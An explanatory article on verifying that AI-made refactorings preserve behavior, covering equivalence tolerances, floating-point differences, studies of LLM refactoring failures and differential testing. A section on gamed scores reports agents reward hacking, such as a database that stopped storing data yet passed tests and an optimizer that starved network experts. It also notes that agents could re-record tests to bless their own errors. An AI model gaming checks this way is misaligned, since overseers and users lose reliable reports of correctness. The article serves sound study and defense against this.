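# Checking that AI-made code changes preserve behavior within an acceptable tolerance

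## What does it mean for changed code to behave the same, and when is exact equality the wrong test?

*Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) describes refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". For example, a programmer might split a long procedure into several short ones, give things clearer names, or remove a needlessly repeated calculation. Optimizing a program to run faster or use fewer resources should also preserve its behavior, as should translating it into another programming language. The word "refactoring" can cover all of these changes, since whoever checks the result must determine each time whether the program still behaves the same.

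Coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code with little supervision, now do much of the work of changing code. Each change comes with an implicit claim that the new program behaves like the old one. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) argue in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* that, without an independent check, this claim is only as trustworthy as the model's reasoning. A check needs a definition of "the same", and the obvious one, identical output, is too weak for some programs and too strict for others.

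### Observable behavior

A check compares the reference, the version of a program that people already trust, with the candidate, the changed version. Observable behavior is everything about a run that someone relies on: the results, the error messages, the data left in storage, the messages sent to other programs, and sometimes the time and memory used.

Very small code changes can alter a program's behavior. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes a short Java program with an empty list and a switch set to "false". The program prints the first item of the list if the switch is on, and "ok" otherwise. When the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA automatically moved a block of this code into its own procedure, the new version fetched the first item before entering the procedure, regardless of the switch. Because the list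 was empty, the program stopped with an error instead of printing "ok". Even experienced developers of the tool could not understand the problem from the first bug report. In another example, a tool moved a procedure to a different part of the program, which made a call inside it reach the wrong target and changed the output from 10 to 20.

Gheyi and colleagues count behavior as preserved if the same outside code, run unchanged against both versions, gets the same returned values, printed text, errors and visible changes of state. When William Opdyke introduced the term refactoring, he asked only that the same inputs give the same outputs. Mens and Tourwé (2004) explain in *A Survey of Software Refactoring* why matching outputs may not be enough. In real-time software, a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. In a small battery-powered device, memory and power use may matter as much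 as the result.

Exact equality is the wrong test if it covers everything somebody could observe, because almost any non-trivial change risks altering some of it, as The Code Whisperer's *what is refactoring* acknowledges. The theoretical notion of observational equivalence has the same problem. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) defines it to mean that no larger program containing one version or the other could tell them apart by its output. If the larger program can read a clock, it can distinguish a version that runs twice as fast, so no optimization would pass. The definition therefore has to name an observer and say what that observer relies on. Observers may also disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that every system has a single true standard of correctness, because one engineer or user may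 expect something that another does not.

Once people have decided what to observe, the reference and the candidate are equivalent if they show the same observable behavior on every permitted input.

### Oracles

In software testing, an oracle is the rule that decides whether a program's output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that output, the oracle needs to draw on the fact that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. The paper calls the place that fact comes from the source of authority. That source limits how far anyone should trust the oracle's verdict.

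When testing a refactoring, testers usually treat the original code's output as correct. This saves them from working out the right answer to every case, which is laborious or impossible for most real programs. But it also means treating the original's faults as correct. If the old function wrongly called 1900 a leap year, a new version that gets the year right has changed the behavior, and the test will reject it. Whether to keep the old mistake is a separate decision, and it may affect other programs that have come to depend on the mistake.

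An oracle raises a false alarm when it rejects an acceptable candidate, and it misses a fault when it accepts an unacceptable one. Some oracles can also return "inconclusive", which is the correct result when the method does not cover the input.

### A formula with three choices in it

Write R(x) for the observable behavior of the reference on an input x, and C(x) for that of the candidate. The general claim of a behavior-preserving change is then:

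For every input x in D, d(R(x), C(x)) ≤ ε

The domain D is the set of permitted inputs. The function d measures the difference between two behaviors. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable difference. Exact equivalence is the special case where ε is zero and d is zero only for behaviors that the observer cannot tell apart.

*A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations* (Westbrook and Chaudhuri, 2013) discusses a substitution that shows the three are independent. An optimizer replaces sin(x), which is slow to compute, with a candidate that returns x. The two are close near zero. At x = 0.1, the sine is 0.099833, so the candidate is off by about 0.00017. If D is the numbers from −0.1 to 0.1, d is the absolute difference, and ε is 0.001, the candidate passes.

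- Widen D to run from −1 to 1, and it fails, because at x = 1 the sine is 0.841 and the difference is 0.159.
- Keep the narrow D but measure the difference as a fraction of the correct value, and it fails again, since 0.00017 is about 0.17% of 0.0998 and the tolerance is 0.1%.
- Keep D and d as they were and shrink ε to 0.0001, and it also fails.

The input set D, the distance d and the tolerance ε each depend on different facts: D on how other code calls the program, d on what the reader of the output cares about, and ε on how much harm a difference does. A distance that suits one kind of data may make no sense for another. Westbrook and Chaudhuri use a number as the distance between two numbers, but a function as the distance between two functions, because the error of replacing sin(x) with x depends on x and on any error already in x.

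Even very exact code needs a definition of which states count as matching. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) compares fast and easy-to-verify versions of the same routines in s2n-bignum, a library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography. Its definition of equivalence includes one rule for when two starting states match and another for when two final states match. If the starting states had to be identical, only identical programs could count as equivalent, because a computer's memory holds the program along with the data.

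The choice of D also determines which behavior goes unchecked. If D contains only the standard test conditions, a program may behave well under them and quite differently just outside them. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) studies such programs. Its definition uses a set of standard inputs, a distance between outputs and a threshold, which correspond to D, d and ε. It adds a second threshold to include inputs close to a standard one. A variant lets the permitted difference in output grow as the input moves away from the standard input.

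"For every input" is the hard part of the formula. For any program A, we can write two more programs, one that prints 1 immediately and one that runs A to its end and then prints 1. These two are equivalent exactly when A eventually stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all programs would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) proves, by a similar argument, that no program can find an input that distinguishes the two programs in every inequivalent pair. These results rule out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof for a particular pair, and people regularly find such proofs.

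Without a proof, the checker runs both versions on some of the inputs. One discrepancy refutes equivalence, but finding none doesn't show that the versions agree on untested inputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends describing a passed test suite as evidence only about the tested behavior. The checker can also require agreement on nearly every input instead of all of them. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) calls two functions approximately equivalent if they disagree with probability at most ε on an input drawn at random from a stated population. This ε limits how often the functions disagree, but not by how much. A payroll program that overpays one employee in ten thousand by a million dollars would pass at ε = 0.001, even though the error would exceed any sensible limit on size.

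### Why computer arithmetic makes differences

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation: a fixed number of significant digits, multiplied by a power of two. The common format called double precision keeps 53 binary digits, roughly 16 decimal ones, and single precision keeps 24, as Exploring Binary's *The Spacing of Binary Floating-Point Numbers* sets out. A number that needs more digits has to go to a neighbour that fits. *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) gives the two facts that matter most here. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so large numbers lie further apart. And the usual rule, round to nearest, keeps the relative error of a single operation within a limit u, the unit roundoff:

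computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

For a format with t binary digits u is 2⁻ᵗ, which for double precision means 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. (The rule holds outside the range of extremely small numbers and as long as the result is not too large for the format.)

An error of one part in nine thousand trillion looks harmless. Now add three numbers, 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1, in two orders.

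(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart. The exact value of −10¹⁶ + 1 falls midway between two of them and is rounded to the one whose last binary digit is even, which is −10¹⁶, so the 1 is lost. The rounding error is well within the limit u, but the next addition cancels the large numbers and leaves 0. Both programs compute the same sum in ordinary algebra, and both perform every operation as accurately as the format allows, but one returns 1 and the other returns 0.

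The same thing happens in less contrived code. Wang and colleagues use a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, by repeatedly updating two numbers x and y and counting the steps until they grow past a bound. The optimized version computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y² because it has already computed the squares. The two expressions are equal in algebra, but they can differ in double precision. With x = 1 and y = 10⁻¹⁷, the original expression gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the rewritten one rounds x + y to 1 and gives −10⁻³⁴, which is far smaller and has the wrong sign. This error won't change the count for most pixels, but near the edge of the fractal it may, which would change the pixel's color.

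### The usual numerical test

For numbers, the most common choice of d and ε is a test with two allowances, an absolute tolerance (atol) and a relative tolerance (rtol):

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

NumPy, the standard library for numerical work in Python, uses rtol = 0.00001 and atol = 0.00000001 by default. Suppose the reference gives 200 and the candidate gives 200.001. The allowance is 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × 200, or just over 0.002. The difference is 0.001, so the candidate passes. A candidate value of 200.003 would differ by 0.003 and fail.

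The relative part suits floating-point numbers because their rounding errors grow with their size. But if the reference is exactly 0, the relative allowance is also 0, and without an absolute part the test would reject a candidate that returned 10⁻³⁰. *Floating-point numbers* notes that any finite error is infinite relative to zero. The absolute part can be too lenient with small numbers. With NumPy's settings, a candidate five times as large as a reference of 0.000000001 passes, because the difference between them is smaller than atol. NumPy's documentation warns that the default atol is unsuitable for numbers much smaller than one.

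The test is also asymmetric because it scales the allowance only by the reference value. With rtol at 10% and atol at zero, an output of 100 passes against a reference of 111, but an output of 111 fails against a reference of 100. Accidentally swapping the two versions can therefore change the outcome.

The default tolerances deserve little weight. A reply to the forum question *What is the mathematical terms or idea for torch.isclose?* said that PyTorch, a library for neural networks, took its values from NumPy, which had used them since about its first recorded version. PyTorch's testing function does vary the relative tolerance with the number format. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) reports that the function allows 0.0000013 for single precision and 0.016 for bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. Deriving a tolerance from the calculation itself is a separate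 problem.

### Honest reasons for a difference

Reordered arithmetic is probably the most common reason that exact equality is the wrong test. A compiler may replace x ÷ 10 with x × 0.1 if its settings permit, because multiplication is faster. In double precision, 3 ÷ 10 prints as 0.3 and 3 × 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004. On a graphics processor (GPU), which runs thousands of small calculations at once, the speed comes from the freedom to reorder. According to Shi, a correct kernel (a function that runs on a GPU) must follow a precision plan, which fixes the number format of each stored value and running sum but leaves open the order of additions and how the work is split into blocks. Shi concludes that this freedom rules out bit-for-bit testing, which would in effect fail the optimizations it was supposed to check.

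Parallel scheduling can make the same code give different results from one run to the next. If eight processors each add up part of a list and the program combines the partial sums as they arrive, the order of addition can vary between runs, which may change the last digits of the total. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so these soon affect the visible result. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) says that bit-for-bit identical results are often unattainable for climate models because of chaos and the variety of hardware and software in use. For a change that should not affect the scientific conclusions, such as a new compiler version, the useful test is whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old. This test does not apply to a change that adds new physics, because the results should then differ.

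Programs that use random numbers differ for a simpler reason. If a change makes a simulation draw its numbers in a different order, its outputs will differ even with the same starting seed, though the probability of each output may be unchanged. So d has to compare distributions of outputs. *Equivalence and Similarity Refutation for Probabilistic Programs* (2024) uses the Kantorovich distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. Two programs are close if that distance is below ε.

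An exact comparison can fail because of harmless differences in order, formatting or generated values. A database asked for all customers in Ohio, with no order specified, may list them differently after an update. Two versions may write the same record with its fields in a different sequence or with extra spaces. A log entry includes the time of day, and each new customer order gets a new identification number. *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (CodeReport Global, 2026) recommends freezing the clock and the random seed where possible, and removing only the varying fields that don't matter. It is easy to ignore too much. For example, a comparison that sorts every list first can't detect that a search engine has stopped ranking its results.

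A difference in speed can also change the output. A faster candidate may meet a deadline that the reference missed, and return an answer where the reference returned an error. Whether that is an improvement or a regression depends on what the callers expect.

### Where equality is the right test

A difference that has no such cause is still an error. For example, accounting programs usually hold amounts as whole numbers of cents, and adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in its storage. If a refactored ledger is off by one cent, something is wrong with it. Programs that mix fractions and cents need particular care, because rounding can turn a tiny difference into a whole cent, and a tolerance that was reasonable before rounding is then no longer useful. Suppose a program rounds a charge of $1.005 to the nearest cent, with halves going up. A version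 that multiplies by 100 in double precision gets 100.49999999999999 and charges 100 cents, while a version that keeps tenths of a cent as whole numbers gets exactly 100.5 and charges 101.

In many file formats, programs find each item by its position, so one extra byte shifts everything after it. Exact equality is then the natural test, but it matters what you compare. Two compression programs can write different files that unpack to the same document. If users only ever see the document, d should compare the unpacked text.

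Compilers have similarly little room for deviation, since changing one bit of an instruction makes it a different instruction. CodeReport Global describes an extreme version of the byte test in a project led by Maurice Heumann, where AI agents reconstructed the source code of a commercial game. His team compiled the reconstructed functions with the original tools and compared the bytes with those of the original game, except that for references to other parts of the program, they checked only that each still pointed to the same place. Heumann found the method slow and brittle, because a compiler's output can vary even when the behavior stays the same. For most compiler changes, it would be enough for the compiled programs to compute the same results.

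Access rules allow no tolerance, because a hospital system either opens a patient's record to a given person or refuses. The natural d is 0 when the two decisions agree and 1 when they differ, so any ε below 1 requires equality. Averaging d over many requests can hide a serious error, since a candidate that matches the reference in 999,999 cases out of a million may have opened a record to someone who shouldn't see it in the remaining one.

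Several of these situations often occur in the same program, and each part of its behavior then needs its own measure and tolerance. The table gives typical choices for five kinds of software.

| Context | What to observe | Measure of difference | Kind of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Pay, tax and deductions for each employee; records written | Difference in cents, employee by employee | Zero |
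| Image rendering | Color of each pixel | Difference in color level per pixel, or a score modeled on human vision | Small limit per pixel, plus a cap on how many pixels may exceed it |
| Neural-network kernel | Each number in the output | Absolute and relative error against a more precise calculation | Numerical limit that depends on the number format, the length of the sums and the input |
| Climate model | Long-run averages and variability of temperature, rainfall and the like | Distance from an ensemble, meaning many runs of the reference from slightly different starting points | Statistical: within the natural spread of the ensemble |
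| Web service | Replies, error codes, stored data, requests to other services, response time | Field-by-field comparison, ignoring only listed fields such as timestamps | Zero for the fields compared; an upper limit for response time |

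## How often do AI-made refactorings change behavior without the tests noticing?

Most programs come with a test suite, a set of inputs with their expected results, and developers usually accept a refactoring if the suite still passes. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) found that language models changed the program's behavior in about 26% of the refactorings analyzed, and that the existing tests missed about a fifth of those changes. Experiments on newer models and larger programs are harder to compare because they measured somewhat different things.

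A simple error can get past a test suite. Suppose a function returns the position of the largest number in a list, choosing the first position if there is a tie, and a refactored version chooses the last instead. The two agree on any list with a single largest number, such as [4, 9, 2], but on [4, 9, 9] the original returns the second position and the refactored version returns the third. If none of the tests contains a tie, the refactored version passes.

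### Thousands of refactorings of small programs

Dristi and Dwyer took 364 Python programs from three collections of programming exercises: HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of single functions, and APPS, which has complete programs. Six models refactored each program twice, once for speed and once for simplicity, which gave 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer told the models to return the original unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

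The researchers then used differential fuzzing, in which a tool generates many inputs and runs both versions on each. They tested each function on 2,000 inputs and each complete program on 1,000. They limited the inputs to those each program should accept, using rules that GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked. They counted a refactoring as not equivalent if any output differed. They left out refactorings that failed to compile or ran out of time, and analyzed the remaining 3,538.

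| Collection | Tests per program | Refactorings analyzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 (26%) | 202 |

The best model, GPT-4o, changed behavior in 19% of its refactorings, and the worst, Codestral, in 35%. For some models, the rate varied widely by task. GPT-4o changed behavior in 9% of cases when simplifying HumanEval functions but in 29% when optimizing APPS programs. Across all models, though, the rate was about 26% for both simplification and optimization.

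A reviewer looking at a passing test suite needs a different number, the share of passing refactorings that changed the program's behavior. Fuzzing found no difference in 2,605 refactorings. If all of those passed their tests, then 2,807 passed in total, and 202 of them, about 7%, were not equivalent to the original code.

More tests did not obviously help. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, yet both suites missed about 22% of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tests, because the APPS programs are also more complex and so have more places where a change could go undetected.

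The 26% could be too low or too high. Fuzzing, like any testing, can miss differences. Dristi and Dwyer also excluded 830 refactorings, and if all of those were broken, the failure rate would be 40%. But the comparison required identical outputs, so a candidate that differed from the reference only in the last digit of a fraction would have counted as not equivalent, even if no user would care. They leave a closer look at individual cases to future work, so it is unclear how many of the 933 would matter to anyone.

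The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other five are open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters. Each had one attempt and returned code without running it. A current agent would normally run the test suite and fix whatever failed. This could eliminate many of the 731 changes that the tests caught, but the agent would still not know about the 202 that they missed. Agents that work this way may therefore change behavior much less often, while the tests miss a larger share of the remaining changes.

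### Larger programs and newer models

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to professional work. The researchers collected 100 large refactorings, each spanning many files, that human developers had made in 87 open-source projects, and asked agents to refactor the same code. The projects had about 1,600 tests on average. The score, called alignment, combines whether the project's tests still pass with whether automatic rules detect the intended new code patterns and no longer detect the old ones.

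The best agent reached an alignment of 69.6% when given a detailed description of the refactoring, but no agent reached 8% when given only a short phrase naming the area to improve. Letting agents propose several refactorings and picking the one closest to the human choice raised the score to at most 20.6%. The agents often took shortcuts or made changes too small to solve the problem.

The missing 30% is not a rate of behavior change, because an agent that preserved behavior but chose a different design than the human developers would still score badly. A good score doesn't guarantee equivalence either, since it relies on the project's own tests. The benchmark accepted projects with as few as ten tests and required only 30% of a project's tests to pass before the agent began. A test that already fails can't reveal a new fault. The benchmark would also miss changes like the 202 that fuzzing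 exposed in the small programs.

SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents resolve real issues reported to open-source projects, provides some evidence of how much such project tests miss. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), who found that 7.8% of the solutions the benchmark counted as correct failed the developers' own tests, which the benchmark's verdict didn't depend on. These solutions came from a subset that people had already screened for vague descriptions and for tests that rejected valid solutions. Since resolving an issue usually means changing what the program does, the 7.8% reflects the quality of the checking and can't serve as an error rate for refactoring.

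For newer models, the most direct comparison of old and new code is *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study started with five programs that manage computing resources, such as one that decides which GPU in a cluster should host which AI model. Three optimization systems, each used with GPT-5 and with Claude Opus 4.6, produced 30 new programs. Zhou and colleagues then had agents search for valid inputs on which a new program did worse than the original.

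They found 49 weaknesses. In 25 cases the new program was slower than the original by more than a set factor, and in 11 it used more memory by more than a set factor. In 7 it crashed or returned an invalid result where the original had worked, and in 6 it returned a valid but worse solution. An ordinary test that checked only whether the result was valid would have missed 42 of the 49, even with the inputs that exposed them.

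The optimized program is meant to find a better assignment than the original, so their outputs should differ. The two have to be compared on the quality of the solution and the time and memory it takes. The original program for assigning models to GPUs had 45 lines of code. It took the models one at a time and put each on the GPU under the least pressure. One optimized version had 456 lines and tried many orders and rules, followed by rounds of moves and swaps. It scored higher on the benchmark, but its running time grew much faster with the size of the cluster, which needs a new assignment quickly when demand shifts. Another version had only 66 lines, but for each GPU it considered, it looked through all the others. Doubling the number of GPUs would roughly double the original's running time and quadruple that of the 66-line version.

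Zhou and colleagues found that newer models still produce optimized programs with serious regressions outside the benchmark. They deliberately looked for bad inputs, so their count doesn't show how often a user would run into one.

### Refactoring mixed with other work

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what the agent was trying to do. The goal is less clear in everyday work, because agents also tidy up code while adding a feature or fixing a bug.

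In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 14,998 commits, or saved sets of changes, that agents had made to open-source Java projects. An automatic tool detected refactorings in 5,789 of them. The researchers then searched the commit messages for words that indicate an intention to refactor. In the revised version of the paper, 36.6% of the refactorings (18,801 of 51,412) were in commits whose messages contained no such words. This figure replaces the 53.9% in the first version, which covered the same number of commits but counted fewer than a third as many refactorings.

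Horikawa and colleagues take the 36.6% as a sign that agents mix refactoring with other work, but the figure doesn't measure mixing directly. Their word list includes general stems such as "fix", "add" and "chang", so a commit called "Fix login error" that also renamed a few variables would count as explicitly intended as refactoring. The figure would miss that mixing. It would also wrongly count a pure refactoring with a vague message, such as "Update user service", as mixed. It is safer to conclude that commit messages are a poor guide to what commits contain, since even with such a broad list, 1,882 of the 5,789 commits with refactorings had messages that matched nothing on it. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of all the commits studied, so the results may not hold for other agents.

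Many of these refactorings are small. In the commits that did announce a refactoring, the most common operation was renaming a variable (7.6%), which is usually harmless. Changing a variable's type was nearly as common (6.8%) and can easily change behavior, for example if the new type can't hold large enough numbers or rounds fractions differently. A reviewer skimming a bug fix could easily take both for routine cleanup. Projects accepted 87% of the agents' proposed changes, so most of this code ended up in use.

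Human developers also mix refactoring with other changes. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) compared how people and agents resolve reported issues, testing agents from three frameworks with twelve language models, and found that people included refactorings more often. Agents may still create a larger reviewing problem because they can produce so many changes.

Combining a refactoring with a feature change makes it harder to check the new code against the old. Suppose an agent adds discount codes to an online shop and reorganizes the price calculation in the same commit. A comparison of old and new totals will show expected differences for discounted orders. If the reorganization also changed how the shop rounds sales tax, those differences will appear in the same list, and someone has to work out which part of the commit caused each one. If the agent had made two commits, the reviewer could have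 required the reorganization to leave every total unchanged and checked the discounts separately.

### Slips, thin tests and gamed scores

The simplest cause of a behavior change is a model's mistake about what the code does, as in the tied-numbers example. Dristi and Dwyer's models probably made mostly errors of this kind. They had no score to improve and never saw test results, so nothing rewarded them for changing what a program did.

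A thin test suite can let such slips go unnoticed, though it doesn't cause them. Krentsel and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for cases where a program violates a stated requirement under conditions the check should have covered, but passes anyway. Better tests can narrow this gap, and a proof can sometimes close it.

That may not be enough if the agent has raised its score by dropping something that nobody had thought to require or test, which researchers call reward hacking. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary missed fault using the example of a race, a fault in which two parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. A race that merely escapes the tests is an ordinary missed fault. But an agent might remove the locks that prevent the interference because the program runs faster without them. If the tests lack the kind of workload that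 would expose the race, the faster version gets the higher score, and this is reward hacking. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because the process keeps whichever version scores best.

Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, describe a system they built in which AI agents write, test and repeatedly revise a simple database to make it faster. The database has to store values under keys and return them on request. After about twelve rounds without progress, its speed suddenly rose about sixfold, and it still passed all the correctness checks. A human reviewer found the improvement surprising, read the code, and saw that the database had stopped storing the data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only a short seed for each one and recomputed the value when it was requested.

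In the correctness checks, each returned value matched the value the test had supplied. The database could not have returned real data, which would not have followed the pattern.

The agents had written this database from scratch, so there was no reference to compare it with. Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the database, point out that an existing program helps because it contains many decisions that no one wrote down. But running a conventional database alongside the new one on the same benchmark would have shown identical answers. The comparison needs values that the new database can't predict. Liu and colleagues recommend such values, and tests that restart the database or put its memory under pressure. They also added an agent that periodically inspects the code for shortcuts and writes new tests to catch them.

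Another of their databases calculated each item's position in memory directly from its key. This worked because the keys in the test were closely spaced whole numbers. With most real keys, different items would have landed in the same place and the database would have returned wrong results without warning. Liu and colleagues note that the shortcut would be legitimate if the user had said that all keys would be like those in the test. The code is a good optimization if somebody agreed to restrict the domain D, but a serious fault if the agent inferred the restriction from the test data.

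A program can at least check this kind of assumption. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes GenDB-V, a database engine written by agents and presented as formally verified. In one of its modes, the agents had hard-coded how the benchmark's data generator numbers customers and orders, which made one slow operation very fast. The code checks whether the data follows this numbering, which can protect users from wrong answers, but speed on the benchmark still poorly predicts speed on other data.

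Krentsel and colleagues list another case, in which an optimizer had to balance the load among the "experts", or specialized parts, of a neural network. It improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The people who set the task needed to require that every expert receive work, because more realistic test data would not have prevented this.

One way to detect gamed scores is to keep part of the evaluation hidden. *SpecBench* (2026) counts an optimization as reward hacking if it improves a public score but not a private one, which is based on more complex uses of the same program. This method is practical but doesn't distinguish causes very well, since a sincere optimization that happens to work only on the public cases would get the same label.

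Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the weaknesses they had found in AI-optimized programs. Warnings in the prompt did not prevent the weaknesses. Penalizing programs for each weakness during optimization kept them out of the final versions, but it also reduced the gains on the benchmark. In some cases the best robust program scored little better than the human-written one. At least some of the original improvement had therefore come from sacrificing behavior that the benchmark did not measure.

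## What can running both versions side by side show?

Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same input and uses the old version's behavior as the expected result. It can therefore catch behavior changes on inputs for which nobody wrote down an expected result, which a test suite can't do. William McKeeman introduced the method under that name in 1998 to find faults in C compilers by giving several of them the same randomly generated programs. It suits refactoring well because a trusted version already exists and can process as many inputs as the tester can supply.

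### One comparison, step by step

Suppose an agent has rewritten the part of an online shop that accepts orders. The program takes a customer and a basket, reduces the stock, saves the order, charges the customer's card and sends a confirmation email. A comparison of the old and new versions would go like this:

1. Fix the starting state. Both versions need the same stock, customers, settings, clock and random seed, and each needs its own copy of the database. If they shared one and the old version sold the last umbrella, the new version would correctly report that umbrellas had sold out, and the tester would have a difference that has nothing to do with the code.
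2. Pick an input, such as a basket with two umbrellas and a discount code. The tester can generate it or take it from a record of real orders.
3. Run both versions. Stand-ins for the card company and the email server record each message and return a fixed reply, so that no customer pays twice.
4. Normalize what may legitimately differ. The old version might number the new order 5012 and the new version 8840. It is better to replace both numbers with the same label wherever they occur than to delete them, because the comparison will then still reveal a confirmation email that quotes the wrong order.
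5. Compare everything that someone relies on: the page the customer gets, the saved order, the remaining stock, the charge and the email. A version that displays the right total but charges the card twice would pass a comparison of the page alone.
6. Shrink any failing input. If the versions disagree on a basket of 40 items, a tool can remove items one by one and rerun both versions, keeping every removal after which they still disagree. It may end with a single five-cent item at a 10% discount. Since the discount is half a cent, the fault is probably in the rounding.

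Comparing the old version with itself before testing the new one helps catch false alarms. Any difference between two runs of the same code means that the starting state wasn't fully controlled or that the normalization is incomplete. Too much normalization, on the other hand, can hide real differences. To check for that, the tester can put a deliberate fault into a copy of the old version and make sure that the comparison finds it.

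### Where the inputs come from

The simplest fuzzers, tools that generate inputs automatically, draw random values that follow the rules for a valid input. These rules matter because a random string of characters is almost never a valid order, so both versions would reject it for the same uninteresting reason. Coverage-guided fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input runs. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and makes small changes to it to try to reach more of the code.

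Recorded production traffic, the requests that real users sent, can expose undocumented behavior that users have come to depend on. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service that customers' programs use to reach its Claude models. Claude wrote a first Rust version of the service's core in about a week, but users of a live system often rely on quirks that its test suite doesn't cover. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the existing Python one and had teams of Claude agents track down and fix the differences. The checking took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

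Recordings have gaps too. A week of shop orders from June contains no end-of-year accounts and nothing dated 29 February, and it may have no failed payments. Recordings may also contain personal data that the tester has to remove, preferably while keeping the oddities that made the recording useful.

If the old version can't keep running, for example because its hardware is about to be retired, the tester can run it once on a chosen set of inputs and save the outputs as the expected results for later versions. Programmers call these characterization tests because they record what the program does now, right or wrong. The expected results are only files, so an agent can edit or re-record them. If it does so after changing the code, its own mistakes become expected behavior. The recordings should therefore be made before the change, and a person should approve any edit to them.

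### What a clean run proves

Suppose the tester draws n inputs at random and finds no difference. How common could a difference still be? If the versions disagree on a random input with probability p, then n independent inputs all agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

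p ≈ 3/n

After 2,000 clean inputs, the bound is 0.15%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't establish that. In a shop with a million orders a day, a rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 orders a day handled differently. The tester would need three million clean inputs to lower the bound to one in a million.

The formula requires independent inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones, so the number of inputs it runs shouldn't be used in the formula, even though it will often find a fault sooner than random sampling. Recorded requests from the same customer tend to resemble each other, so 2,000 requests from ten customers may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. If an agent has repaired the candidate after a failed comparison, the tester should draw new inputs, since the agent may have fitted its repair to the old ones.

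The bound also applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. The function in the earlier example should return the first position of the largest number in a list, but returns the last one if there is a tie. If the tester draws ten whole numbers between 1 and a million, the largest will occur more than once in only about one list in 200,000, so a run of 2,000 lists would miss the fault 99 times out of 100. The bound of 0.15% would be correct for such lists, but if users supply lists of ten exam grades between 1 and 10, about 43% of their lists would contain a tie for first place.

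### Boundary inputs

Faults often occur where a program changes how it handles input, so a good generator includes inputs from both sides of such boundaries. Typical choices are an empty list, a list with one item, tied values, the last day of a month, and a size just above or below a limit in the code.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives an example with softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each number, then divides each result by the sum of the results. A GPU kernel typically does this in blocks of a fixed size and fills any unused places. The filler should be minus infinity, because e to that power is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Sarkar's faulty kernel used 0, and because e⁰ is 1, each filled place added 1 to the sum. Suppose the list is three zeros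 and the block has four places. The correct output is one third for each number, but the filler raises the sum from 3 to 4, so the kernel returns one quarter.

A list that fills the block exactly needs no filler, so the error doesn't occur. Sarkar found that the kernel failed in none of 10 cases with regular sizes and in 6 of 10 with boundary sizes. It failed with lists of 3 numbers but not with lists of 256. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence anyway, since they leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. But more runs on lists of 256 numbers would not have exposed this fault, because those lists need no filler.

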